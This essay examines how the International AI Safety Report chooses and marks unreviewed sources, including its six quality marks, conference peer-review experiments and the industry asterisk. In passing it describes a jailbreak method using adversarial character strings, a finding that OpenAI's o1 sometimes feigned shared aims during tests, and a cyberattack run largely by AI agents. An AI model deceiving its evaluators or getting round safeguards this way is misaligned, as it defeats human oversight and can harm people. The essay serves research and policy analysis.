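# How the International AI Safety Report chooses and labels sources that were not peer-reviewed

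## The report and the research it has to draw on

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. The report contains no new experiments and makes no policy recommendations. It collects and assesses what others have published, so its quality is limited by the quality of that literature. Much of the literature on advanced AI has never appeared in a journal or at a conference.

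The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak told delegates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea. The UK government published the commissioning statement, *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the same day, 2 November. As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair a report that would summarise "the best of existing research" rather than produce new material.

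Five publications have followed. The first was an interim report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which went online on 17 May 2024, just before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, the second of which is the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). They were added because, as the report's authors argued in a piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the field moves too fast for one report a year. The 2026 report came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, and was announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International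 AI Safety Report.

Over 30 people drafted the 2026 report, most of them from universities and research institutes. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, and to a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop the models that the report assesses.

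None of these reviewers has a veto. The UK government's ground rules of 1 February 2024, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers, content and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask for a footnote or an appendix, and the interim report has a section of differing views. Those procedures applied only to the interim report and the 2025 report. For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The UK government goes further and claims that industry and government had no influence over the content of the 2025 report. Companies did comment on the drafts, and the writers took up some of the comments, so the claim is true only in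 the sense that no company or ministry could insist on a change. The writing team and the Chair therefore decide whether a citation stays when a reviewer objects to it.

### Kinds of source

In peer review, independent researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) opens with a chart of how leading models scored on difficult tests, and the chart's sources are a good sample of the research the report has to draw on. One is a 2024 paper by Jimenez and colleagues on SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix real software problems. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted it after peer review.

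A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. Most preprints in this field appear on arXiv, a free repository whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. The chart's example is a November 2024 paper by Glazer and colleagues on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A preprint can later become a peer-reviewed publication. SWE-bench had been on arXiv since October 2023 and was a preprint until the conference accepted it.

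Grey literature covers reports, blog posts, datasets and policy documents that organisations issue outside journals and conferences. Preprints are sometimes included, but it is clearer to treat them separately because they are at least written as research papers. The chart cites Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and publishes its data on its website. For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios of how AI might develop.

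A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's own document describing a model, its tests and its safeguards. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), cites Anthropic's own document on its Claude 3 models for the finding that Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

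### Why so much of the research stays outside journals

The 2024 ground rules give the speed of the field as one reason for admitting unreviewed sources. The UK government wrote that the field "is developing at pace" and that not all sources would therefore be peer-reviewed, and Bengio repeated this almost word for word in the interim report. Peer review can take months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a preprint about it in January 2025, and its peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* that September, about eight months later, which is not slow for a journal. A report limited to peer-reviewed sources could not have cited DeepSeek's account of R1 until then.

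Sometimes there is not even a preprint. After writing for the 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note to the front of the report saying that o3 had scored much higher than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, but that there was no public information about what it could do in the real world. The evidence then consisted of scores that OpenAI had chosen to share about a model it had not released.

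Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The large machine-learning conferences each have one deadline a year and take several months to decide. Researchers commonly post a paper on arXiv around the time they submit it, and their colleagues read it, build on it and cite it from there. By the time a conference accepts the paper, most of the people who need it have already seen it, and if the conference rejects it, the preprint stays up. Researchers are therefore under much less pressure to publish in a reviewed venue, particularly if they are not looking for an academic job.

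The main obstacle to peer review of the companies' documents is secrecy, not speed or habit. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how the training data was assembled, citing competition and safety. An academic reviewer would normally ask for these details. Other evidence exists only inside a company. Bengio and colleagues rely on companies' security analyses for the finding that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in cyberattacks, because the companies can see how people use their systems and outsiders mostly cannot. They also rely on companies for the finding that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A review that excluded company documents would have to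 leave out most of this evidence or rely on newspaper reports of the same documents.

Independent institutes are another source of research. Epoch AI, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and the Centre for the Governance of AI all had staff on the writing team for the 2025 report, the 2026 report or both. Organisations like these write largely for governments and companies, which cannot wait for a conference deadline to get answers. Some of their output would also be hard to turn into a paper, such as a dataset that the institute keeps adding to, which has no final version for reviewers to check.

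Lin and colleagues (2020), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, provide the best-known count of how many preprints in computer science, the field that includes AI, reach a peer-reviewed venue. In a sample posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017, about 77% eventually did. Matching titles found published versions of 66%, and a language model that compared texts by meaning found another 11% that had come out under new titles.

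That 77% is higher than one might expect from the way people talk about arXiv, but it overstates how many sources in a report of this kind have passed peer review when they are cited. The study counted papers published at any time up to its search, whereas the writing team has to cite many papers within months of posting, when a good part of that 77% would still have been waiting for a decision. The sample also ends before large language models became consumer products, and it does not separate AI safety from the rest of computer science. By design, it excludes anything never posted on arXiv, including nearly all system cards and institute reports. The share of AI safety research that passes peer review is probably lower than 77%, but the study does not show how much lower.

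### arXiv tightens its rules

On 31 October 2025 arXiv changed its practice for computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. It now considers such a paper only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it, and review at a conference workshop generally does not count. Authors must supply documentation, and the news site 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that papers without it would probably be rejected. arXiv made the change because of the volume of submissions, saying that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that large language models had made them easy to produce on demand. Its computer science listing for that month, *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), has 15,237 entries.

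arXiv has since gone after machine-written papers more directly, with a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work, as 404 Media reported. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the ban as chair of arXiv's computer science section, is also a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

Under the October 2025 change, papers with new experimental results still need no peer review to appear on arXiv. Surveys and position papers now do, and they make up a fair part of the writing on AI safety and governance, where many questions are hard to study by experiment. An author who does not want to wait for review can publish on an institute's website or a blog instead. If many do so, the rule will turn some would-be preprints into grey literature without getting any more of them reviewed. For those who do wait, conference reviewers in effect also decide whether a paper can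 appear on arXiv, so the quality of their reviews matters more.

### What conference peer review establishes

A machine-learning conference typically sends each submission to three or four volunteers who work on related problems. Over a few weeks, they read it, score it and write comments. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. The reviewers look at whether the work is new and whether the evidence supports its claims, but they seldom rerun the experiments.

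NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice measured how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it is assigned. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees that independently judged the same random tenth of the submissions, 166 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most submissions are rejected and the committees agreed on most of the rejections. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of the papers, or roughly 37. The 43 disagreements split about evenly between papers accepted only by one committee and papers accepted only by the other, so each committee rejected 21 or 22 of the 37 papers the other accepted, or about 57%. Two committees accepting papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of all papers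 (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), and each would have rejected 77.5% of the other's choices. The real committees did better than a lottery, but by less than most authors would hope.

The conference repeated the exercise in 2021, when it had more than 9,000 submissions, over five times as many as in 2014. It again gave a random 10% of papers to two independent committees, which this time disagreed on 23% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. So the growth of the field had not made reviewing noticeably worse. They also found that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary, because the committees would then be choosing among the papers that reviewers disagree about most.

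Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers, many of which had been published elsewhere, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the review had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the conclusion fits the numbers from both experiments.

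Both experiments measured agreement between committees, and two committees can agree on a paper whose results are wrong. Acceptance shows that several competent people read the paper and found no reason to reject it. That is some evidence of quality, but much less than the verification a minister or official may imagine on seeing the words "peer-reviewed". A conference may also have rejected a good preprint mostly because of which reviewers the paper happened to get.

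Peer review still matters, though, because it seems to filter out the weakest work, and system cards don't go through it. The papers in these experiments were also all written for reviewers, with methods and results set out for scrutiny, so the findings don't show that a system card is as good as a conference paper. Admitting only reviewed papers would have excluded most of the recent evidence and left part of the selection to chance, while admitting everything would have left the writing team with no filter. The 2024 ground rules instead called for "only high-quality sources", reviewed or not, and the interim report listed six signs of a high-quality source.

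## The six marks of a high-quality source

In the 2024 ground rules, the UK government asked for high-quality sources but did not define the phrase. In a press release, it said that best practice in similar projects, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had inspired the rules.

In the interim report, Bengio added a list of six points, which he printed again in the 2025 report. According to the list, a high-quality source is a piece that

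1. "constitutes an original contribution that advances the field";
2. engages comprehensively with the existing scientific literature, refers to other people's work where appropriate and interprets it accurately;
3. "discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith";
4. clearly describes its methods and critically discusses the choice of them;
5. clearly highlights its methodological limitations;
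6. "has been influential in the scientific community".

Under two other paragraphs of the ground rules, reports should be transparent about the sources they use, and they should acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they cite, "where relevant". So a high-quality source could have known weaknesses and still be included, provided the writers mentioned them.

### What the points require

Originality is an odd mark to put first. Read strictly, it excludes anything that only summarises other people's work, including the International AI Safety Report itself. Yet the 2026 report credits a diagram of a neural network to the 2025 report, which seems reasonable. A more serious problem is that the requirement also counts against replications. Repeating an experiment and getting the same result adds little that is original in the usual sense, but it is more useful than another new finding to someone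 deciding whether to believe the result.

The point about literature contains three demands. The last, that a piece interpret earlier research accurately, takes the most work to check because the checker has to have read that research. Bengio wrote in a blog post that the interim report had 40 pages of citations. It seems unlikely that the writers checked every cited source this way, given that they had about six months for the whole report.

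A reader can easily see whether a piece discusses objections. Judging whether the discussion is in good faith is harder, because the reader has to infer the author's intentions from the text, for instance from whether the objections are ones a real opponent would make.

The points on methods and limitations are probably the most useful to a writer deciding whether to trust an unreviewed result, because they make the result checkable. Both require only disclosure, though, so a study of eight people satisfies them if it clearly reports its sample size. They don't require authors to release data or code, and they don't exclude a study however serious its limitations are.

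Unlike the other marks, influence can't be judged by reading the document, because it depends on what other researchers did afterwards. Some may have cited the paper to attack it. Influence also differs from reviewers' approval, as the follow-up to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment showed.

Apart from influence, the list describes how a careful academic paper is written, and a peer reviewer would look at much the same things. The writing team in effect does the reviewing that a journal or conference has not done, but authors don't answer the team as they would answer peer reviewers.

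The list doesn't cover who paid for the work, whether the author sells the product being tested, or whether anyone else has obtained the same result. These omissions matter at least as much as what the list includes. The ground rules call for transparency about the interests of people who contribute to the report, but not about those of the people it cites. Independence is the most obvious mark to add, because companies publish much of the evidence about their own models. The asterisk in the reference lists makes up for some of this by marking company sources, but only after the decision to cite them.

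### "Criteria" and "indicators"

The two editions introduce the list with almost the same sentence, but the interim report calls the points "criteria" for a high-quality source and the 2025 report calls them "indicators". The points are identical except that "This piece" became "The piece" in the last one.

A criterion is part of the standard. If engagement with the literature is a criterion of quality, a piece that ignores the literature falls short of the standard, and citing it is at least in tension with a promise to cite only high-quality sources. An indicator is only evidence of quality, as a fever is evidence of an infection, so a source can lack one of the indicators and still be good, or show all six and be wrong.

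The newer word fits what the writers were already doing. The interim report relied on Anthropic's own document for the performance of Claude 3, and developers' accounts of their new products don't usually discuss objections at length. If Bengio had treated the points as strict criteria, he would have had to remove documents like that.

The introduction to the 2025 report gives no reason for the change, which may have been just an editor's preference. The new wording makes the rule harder to break. The promise to cite "only" high-quality sources is still absolute, but a critic can no longer show a breach by pointing to a single point that a source fails to meet. This would have been difficult even under the older wording, because both editions say that the criteria or indicators "include" the six points, which leaves room for unlisted ones.

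### The list and the 2026 report

The 2026 report does not list the six points in "About this Report" or the Introduction, where a reader of the earlier editions would look for them. Bengio and colleagues write there that they considered a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic work published before December 2025, and they call the evidence base uneven. Some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence. For others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, they had to use modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They do not explain in these sections how good a source had to be for them to include it.

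The original promise about high-quality sources seems to have remained in force while the writing team was preparing the 2026 report, though it did not originally include the six points. The promise is one of the general principles in the ground rules. The UK government limited only the later paragraphs, on organisation and procedure, to the first two publications. It also wrote that the principles should be reviewed and updated before any further report, but the web page that carries the rules for Bengio and his panel records just one change between February 2024 and July 2025, to the list of panel members.

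A printed definition would have been more useful in 2026 than before. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which academics had been publishing on for years. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to emerging risks because, they explain, policymakers' difficulties are greatest "where scientific understanding is thinnest". The writers are also least likely to find peer-reviewed papers on those subjects.

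### No pass mark

Neither introduction gives a minimum number of points, so a writer cannot tell whether a source that satisfies four of the six is good enough. The points are also unweighted, so a paper that hides its methods ranks no lower than one that few people have read, though most researchers would worry far more about the hidden methods.

If each mark is either met or not met, there are 64 possible combinations. A rule requiring all six marks would admit one of them. Requiring at least five would admit 7, at least four would admit 22, and at least three would admit 42. Real sources are not spread evenly over the combinations, so these figures are not shares of the literature. Still, the list could be very strict or quite lax depending on how many marks a source must meet, and nobody has published that number.

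It is also unclear who applies the list. The Chair's authority over content presumably extends to citations, but he cannot read every source in such a long report, so the decision must usually fall to whoever drafts the section. In the 2026 report's acknowledgements, the secretariat and writing team thank José Luis León Medina for help with "quality control and formatting of citations", which could mean anything from repairing links to reading the sources and checking them against the text.

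The reports list the works they cite but not the works the writers considered and rejected, so an outsider can't tell whether the six marks have ever led the writers to exclude a source.

Some of the points also conflict. The report admits unreviewed sources for the sake of speed, but influence takes time. A preprint posted in the last week of November 2024 was just early enough for the 2025 report, but it had only about a week to influence anyone. If the writers applied the influence point strictly, they would exclude the very work that the exception for unreviewed sources is meant to admit. They could waive the point for new papers, which is sensible but means that the newest and least examined work faces an easier test. Or they could guess at future influence from the authors' names, which would favour people at famous laboratories.

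Originality and engagement with the literature also conflict, though less sharply. A team that finds something unexpected in a newly released model can publish within days if it skips the literature review, and a policymaker may well prefer a short post now to a thorough paper in six months.

After a meeting of specialists in July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a wider conflict between rigour and timeliness, in which an emphasis on peer review rules out the most current information held by the leading companies. The six marks reduce this conflict, because an unreviewed company document can still be considered. They don't remove it, because a company that keeps its methods secret also does badly on them.

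### Four sources put to the test

The list is easier to assess when applied to particular documents. The four below are of kinds that the report draws on. The judgements are an outside reader's, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

Andy Zou and colleagues, in a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, posted the university preprint on arXiv in July 2023. They described a program that searches for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request when added to it. They developed the strings on openly available models and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper compares the method with earlier attacks and explains it well enough for others to repeat it, and the researchers released their code. Its treatment of objections and limitations is less thorough. The preprint would have failed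 the influence point when it first appeared, but it became a standard reference in the field within a year and would have passed easily by the time of the interim report, although its method and results were the same.

OpenAI's system card for o1 came out in September 2024, together with an early version of the model. It contains test results that few people outside OpenAI could have produced, including Apollo Research's finding, awkward for OpenAI, that the model sometimes pretended during tests to share its developers' aims. OpenAI also warned that its tests might understate what the model could do. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards in the 2026 report, made the same point about all such testing on a podcast, saying that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that can happen (transcript in StationLM's *Inside The Second International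 AI Safety Report*, 2026). However, the system card describes the tests much better than it describes the model. It gives only a general account of the training data and does not disclose the model's size. The document was influential, largely because anyone working on the subject had to know about the model.

METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. In an August 2024 blog post, it compared AI agents with skilled people on software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks. Agents built on the best models of the time completed about the same share of the tasks as people could in roughly half an hour per task. METR described the comparison's method and weaknesses but said little about other research. Specialists follow METR's work closely, although blog posts tend to get fewer formal citations than papers.

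The Reuters story, from February 2023, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. It partly described the method by naming the web-traffic firm whose data UBS had used. As a news report, it had no reason to do anything else on the list. The figure spread widely, but mostly outside science.

| Point | Carnegie Mellon preprint | o1 system card | METR post | Reuters story |
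|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contribution | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Engagement with the literature | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Fair treatment of objections | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Clear methods | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Stated limitations | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence among scientists | Yes, within a year | Yes | Partly | No |

No source satisfies all six points. If the minimum were four clear passes, only the preprint would qualify, and only after people had started to cite it. With a minimum of three, the METR post would also qualify, and with a minimum of two, so would the system card. If "partly" counts as half a point, the preprint scores 5, the system card and the METR post score 4 each, and the Reuters story scores half a point.

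The tie between the system card and the METR post is hard to accept, because OpenAI sells the model it was describing and METR does not, and no point on the list accounts for that. The Reuters story fails on any reading of the rule, but the writers need news reports. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 report, said on the same podcast that systematic figures were rare for harms like the money lost to AI-generated scams or the number of people affected by non-consensual sexual imagery. The writers therefore relied more on incidents reported in the media and on occasional disclosures by AI companies. They may have broken their own rule, but it seems more likely that they had a different idea of quality in mind for these sources.

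### What a citation is meant to show

A writer may cite a document to show what it says, or to show that what it says is true. These two uses require very different evidence, but the six points do not distinguish between them.

In the 2025 report, Bengio lists eleven examples of language models, from o1 to Mistral Large, with a company source for each. These citations only have to establish that the model exists and who made it. The maker's own announcement is the best source for that, and peer review would add nothing. The same goes for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, in which companies set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework is excellent evidence of what a company has promised, but it is close to worthless as evidence of whether the company keeps the promise.

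The interim report used the Claude 3 document in the other way, to support the claim that a model came close to graduate-level experts. Because this is a claim about the model, the methods and limitations matter a great deal. So does the fact that Anthropic both built the model and decided which results to publish.

Many sentences in the report are a mixture. The finding about the safeguards that companies added in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, involves three claims:

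- The companies added safeguards.
- They gave this as their reason.
- The models might in fact help a novice.

System cards are good evidence for the first two claims and much weaker evidence for the third. The report carefully states only what the companies did and what their tests failed to exclude. But a minister's speechwriter could easily turn that into the claim that AI helps novices make biological weapons, with a citation that seems to support it.

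The Reuters story raises the same issue on a smaller scale. It is better evidence that UBS published an estimate than of how many people used ChatGPT, because UBS was working from web traffic and only OpenAI could count the users directly. In the introduction to the 2025 report, Bengio states as fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, without mentioning UBS, calling the figure an estimate or giving a citation that readers could check. The sentence is a minor one, and the figure may well be right.

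News stories about incidents need similar care. Clare said that the number of reported incidents involving deepfakes and similar material had "exploded" during 2025. The stories show that such incidents happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, since journalists may have become more interested. Casper was also cautious about a large cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic, in which AI agents did most of the work. It might be the only incident of its size, he said, or there might be a hundred more that nobody had detected or reported, and companies have reasons to keep quiet when someone misuses their systems.

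A better rule would therefore judge a source together with the claim it has to support. The Reuters story scored only half a point, but it is adequate for the sentence "UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users". The preprint scored 5 and is strong evidence that the attack worked on the chatbots tested in 2023, but it is no evidence about a chatbot released in 2025. The writing team may well work this way already, since most experienced researchers do so by habit, but the six points don't cover how a document is used.

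### What the writers have said about choosing sources

When the UK government (2025) published the 2025 report, it stated that the report's development had followed the principles agreed by the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. This confirms that the promise about high-quality sources applied to that edition, but it does not show how anyone made sure that the writers kept it. In his blog post on the interim report, Bengio praises the more than 70 experts who contributed and the breadth of their views, but he does not explain how they picked the works that fill those 40 pages.

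On the podcast, Clare said that he and the other writers worked under contract to Mila, Bengio's research institute. Casper said they had to incorporate feedback from some of the report's own chairs and advisers, but he recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and did not manage to get it changed. If that is typical, a company cannot get an unwelcome citation removed by complaining about it, though this does not explain how the citation was chosen.

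Clare says hundreds of people reviewed the document, and the specialists among them may do more to keep out bad sources than the list does. A biologist who reads a draft on pathogens will often know that a study did not hold up and can tell the writers. Checking the study against the six points would not have revealed this, because a study can have clear methods, be candid about its limitations and have a large following, and still be wrong.

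Even so, the ground rules and the two introductions do not explain how the writers searched for literature or in which languages, whether anyone compared a source with the six points before citing it, or what happened when two writers disagreed about one. If the team kept notes on such decisions, it did not print them in the reports. A researcher whose paper is missing from the references cannot tell from these documents whether the writers thought it was poor or irrelevant, or never came across it.

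## What the asterisk marks and what it leaves unmarked

Readers cannot tell how the writers judged a source against the six-point list, but they can see whether its reference number has an asterisk, both in the running text and in the reference list. One sentence in the 2025 report has "(841*)" after a remark about AI assistants on smartphones and "(1362)" after a remark about secure hosting. A note at the start of the reference list, after the glossary, explains the difference.

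### The note in three editions

Under the 2025 note, an asterisk marks any report published by a for-profit AI company and any preprint if at least 50% of its authors work for such companies, based on the affiliations listed on the paper. According to the note, the classification is "for informational purposes only" and may not be exhaustive.

The publisher test applies regardless of who wrote the document, so a report by three professors would still carry an asterisk if Anthropic published it. The writers also interpret "report" loosely. The 2025 list has an asterisk on Cohere's documentation page for its Command R+ model, and the interim report has one on the user documentation for Midjourney, an image generator.

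Under the author test, a preprint gets the asterisk when at least half of its authors work for companies. A preprint with three company authors out of six gets it, but one with eight out of 17 (47%) does not, even though it has more company authors.

Every author counts equally, whether they designed the experiment or only commented on a draft. The note doesn't cover how to count authors with two employers, who are common in machine learning. Suppose a preprint has six authors: two work at Google, and a third lists both Google and a university. The preprint gets an asterisk if the third counts as a company author, which makes the share 3/6, but not if she counts as an academic, which makes it 2/6.

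Readers can't easily check whether company staff made up half of a paper's authors, because the references omit affiliations and shorten long author lists. In the second Key Update, for example, Bengio cites a preprint he co-wrote about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The entry has an asterisk but names only the first 17 authors and the last one, who come from companies, non-profits and universities. Readers have to trust the asterisk or look up the full list and the affiliations.

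The interim note has the same 50% threshold, but it refers to an "AI company" without the words "for-profit". Those words, added in 2025, could matter for a developer that is not a business. Bengio marked the preprint on the Falcon language models, which came from LightOn, a French company, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. Under the 2025 wording, the institute's staff would presumably not count towards the 50%.

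The 2026 note introduces the label "industry-affiliated references" and changes the threshold from "at least 50%" to "more than half". The two rules differ only when company authors make up exactly half of the total.

| Authors | At companies | Share | Interim and 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | Asterisk | None |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | Asterisk | None |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | Asterisk | Asterisk |
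| 17 | 8 | 47% | None | None |
| 17 | 9 | 53% | Asterisk | Asterisk |

At least one preprint in the 2026 list seems to fall exactly on the threshold. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* has ten authors. Five appear to have worked at companies at the time (two at Google DeepMind and one each at Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic) and five at universities. Under the new wording, it should not have an asterisk, but it does. The report's writers may have counted one of the ten differently, or they may have kept using the old threshold.

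### One cell out of four

In the 2025 note, the author test applies only to preprints, and the publisher test applies only to material that companies publish themselves. A journal or conference paper therefore gets no asterisk, even if all its authors work for a company. Two questions about each source give four combinations, and only one of them gets the asterisk. The examples below are all from the 2026 list.

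| | Peer-reviewed | Not peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **From a company** | No asterisk: AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* | Asterisk: OpenAI's o1 system card |
| **Not from a company** | No asterisk: a trial of AI tutoring in school mathematics, in *PNAS* | No asterisk: a Stanford preprint on the Mobile ALOHA robot |

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The AlphaFold 3 paper has no asterisk in the interim or 2026 list. The Stanford preprint has none either, though no journal or conference had reviewed the version the writers cited.

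The asterisk marks sources of commercial origin that did not appear in a peer-reviewed venue. Readers who take it to mean "not peer-reviewed" will assume that the robot preprint, which has no asterisk, passed review. They will also miss AlphaFold 3 if they rely on the asterisk to find all company research.

There is a reasonable case for marking only that cell. OpenAI can publish a system card without approval from anyone outside the company, whereas the editors and reviewers of *Nature* could have rejected the AlphaFold 3 paper. A reader who has time to check only some sources should probably start with those that a company both wrote and released.

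The case depends on how much reviewers can get a company to disclose. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the program's code, which drew protests from other researchers, and Google DeepMind released the code only that November. For those six months, outsiders could not rerun the model on their own machines, and in this respect the paper was not much better than an unreviewed company report. Reviewers had more success with DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. In response to their comments, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety.

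The 2026 note no longer mentions preprints. It assigns the asterisk to "papers" with a majority of company authors, a term that includes articles in *Nature*. Read literally, this means both cells in the table's top row should now carry the mark. The list does not follow this rule. AlphaFold 3 is unmarked, and so is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 conference paper, mostly by Google researchers, that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Two *Nature* papers from Google on using language models for medical diagnosis are also unmarked.

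The most likely explanation is that somebody shortened the note and the writers kept to their old practice. The shortening still matters more than the change in the threshold. Readers could work out from the 2025 note why AlphaFold 3 had no asterisk, but readers who have only the 2026 note would have to conclude that AlphaFold 3 is not industry research.

### The same paper with and without an asterisk

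The asterisk depends on where a paper appeared, so it can change when the writers cite a different version. The 2026 list includes DeepSeek's R1 paper twice, as a January 2025 preprint with an asterisk (no. 167) and as the *Nature* version without one (no. 270). In the second Key Update, Bengio cites only the *Nature* version, so R1 has no asterisk there, though nearly all the Chinese and American models listed around it do.

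Papers have also both gained and lost the asterisk between editions. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the false statements that chatbots make, had an asterisk in the interim report, when it was a preprint by researchers at Tencent and elsewhere. By the 2026 report it was an article in the journal *Computational Linguistics* and no longer had the mark. This is how the rule is meant to work, since reviewers had looked at the paper in the meantime.

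The opposite happened to *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, a Google paper showing that transformers could classify images. Bengio cited the version from the International Conference on Learning Representations, which needed no asterisk. The 2026 entry is for the preprint, so the paper gained an asterisk five years after passing peer review. The writers had probably imported a different record of the same paper into their reference software.

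The Chinchilla paper is the best-known case of this kind. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data, and found that developers had been making their models too large for the data they used. The 2026 list marks the preprint, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with an asterisk. NeurIPS accepted a version later that year under another title, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*, which would have had no asterisk if the list had cited it instead.

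The asterisk on Chinchilla is therefore correct under the 2025 rule, and under the 2026 rule it would be correct for either version. But readers can't infer from it that the work never passed review. The new title may also explain why the writers missed the conference version. Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty with changed titles in their study of arXiv.

A writer could remove an awkward asterisk by citing the reviewed version of a company's paper. There is no sign that anyone has done so on purpose. If they had, the 2026 list would not still include marked preprints of Chinchilla and a famous Google conference paper, since both have reviewed versions.

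### Marks that look wrong

Some asterisks don't fit the rule under any version of the source. The 2025 list marks a draft definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative is a non-profit and the document is not a preprint, so neither test applies. Companies took part in the consultation on the definition and some of them fund the Initiative, but the note does not mention funding or consultation.

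The 2025 list also has an asterisk on *Embers of Autoregression*, a preprint from September 2023, and this looks like a plain mistake. The paper argues that language models' errors reflect how they were trained. For instance, they do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words. All five authors were at Princeton University when they posted it. A follow-up by the same five people, about OpenAI's o1, appears two places earlier in the list without an asterisk. One of them, Shunyu Yao, joined OpenAI in 2024, but that would be a reason to look harder at the follow-up rather than the 2023 preprint.

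The 2026 list has a similar pair. OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions from published papers, came mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Its preprint has an asterisk, but the institute's preprint on its OLMo 2 language models does not. Some OpenScholar authors worked elsewhere, including at Meta, but fewer than half worked for for-profit companies, unless the Allen Institute counts as one.

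Octo, a program for controlling robots, has an asterisk in both the 2025 and 2026 lists. Most of its 18 authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and only a few were at Google DeepMind. If the asterisk is an error, it remained in the 2026 edition despite the change in the rule's wording and any checks the writers made of their references.

Two asterisks in the second Key Update are also hard to explain. One is on *STACK*, a preprint about breaking through several layers of safeguards at once. *STACK* came mainly from researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Casper, one of the report's own writers, co-wrote it. The other is on a report about openness in AI by Mozilla and the British think tank Demos. Mozilla is a non-profit foundation that owns a commercial company, so someone may have classed the report as an industry publication, but the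 same reasoning should also have taken Demos's status into account.

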